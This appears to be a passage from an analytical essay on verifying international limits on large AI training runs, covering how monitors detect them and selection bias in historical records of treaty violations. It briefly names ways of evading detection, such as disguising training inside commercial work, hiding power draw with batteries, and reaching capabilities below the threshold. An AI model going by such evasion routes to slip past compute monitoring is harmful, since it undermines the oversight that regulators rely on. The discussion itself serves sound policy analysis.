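A limit on training, however, would apply to any run above a threshold, whatever its purpose, so no one would have to separate military AI from civilian AI. The monitor would have to distinguish large training runs from other computing, which may be easier. As Daley points out, a frontier run needs thousands of advanced chips, with matching power, cooling and networking, and the chips come from a concentrated supply chain. The run also leaves evidence before the model is finished. In hardware tests, detectors recognised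 nearly all undisguised training.

Disguising something makes it harder to recognize but usually makes it work less well. A navy could make a warship look like a merchant vessel, but only with major alterations that made it a worse warship. Disguising AI training likewise makes it less efficient, unless the developer uses batteries to hide its power draw.

Distinguishability can also change, as it did for rockets. If operators kept large training runs at separate sites from customers' work, training would become easier to recognise, for the same reason that missiles did when they moved into silos. But Daley notes that some models gain new abilities by using more computing when they answer questions, without a new training run, and that better algorithms could let a run below the threshold produce what the threshold was meant to prevent. A monitor could then identify every large training run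 correctly and still miss the development that worried it.

Integration is less disputable, because the same data centres serve businesses, researchers and governments. Even if training were easy to recognise, AI computing would belong with warships and aircraft, for which states have accepted limits but tightly restricted inspections. An openly run training site currently fits this group reasonably well, but a site that mixes disguised training with commercial work looks more like biotechnology.

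### What the record leaves out

Historians know about Biopreparat because an insider defected and the state that ran it then collapsed. If a similar programme had no defector and its state survived, it would not appear in any list of cases.

This makes known violations a biased sample. Suppose 50 violators are clumsy and have a 90% chance of exposure, while another 50 are skilled and have a 10% chance. On average, the record will contain 45 clumsy violators and five skilled ones. Someone who studied those 50 cases would conclude that 90% of violators are clumsy, and could not tell from the cases alone that another 50 had escaped.

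Studies of predatory pricing have the same weakness. Bolton and colleagues describe two surveys that cover many of the same court cases. One found attempted predation in seven of 23 cases with informative records, and the other found it in 27 of 40. Both surveys left out disputes that the parties settled, rivals that sold their businesses instead of suing, and cases that nobody brought because no theory yet explained them. Strict laws may also have deterred predation during much of the period, so its rarity in court would be weak evidence of how common it would be without those laws.

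Records of arms agreements have a further bias because states mostly sign the ones they think they can monitor. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missiles they could count from space but failed to agree on anti-satellite weapons. Success in detecting violations of missile treaties is therefore weak evidence of how well a monitor would do with a technology that negotiators had avoided. Vaynman and Volpe reduce this problem by including failed negotiations as well as signed treaties. They cannot include negotiations that governments thought too hopeless to start, and they mainly study whether states reached an agreement and on what terms, not whether the parties kept it.

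The Chinese pollution data are largely free of the first bias, because automatic monitors were installed in both honest and dishonest cities. The second bias applies less to the Biological Weapons Convention, since states signed it without any reliable way to check compliance. Although it is only one case, the convention is the closest precedent for an agreement on a widely used technology whose military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish. Within a few years, one of its main sponsors was violating it on a vast scale.
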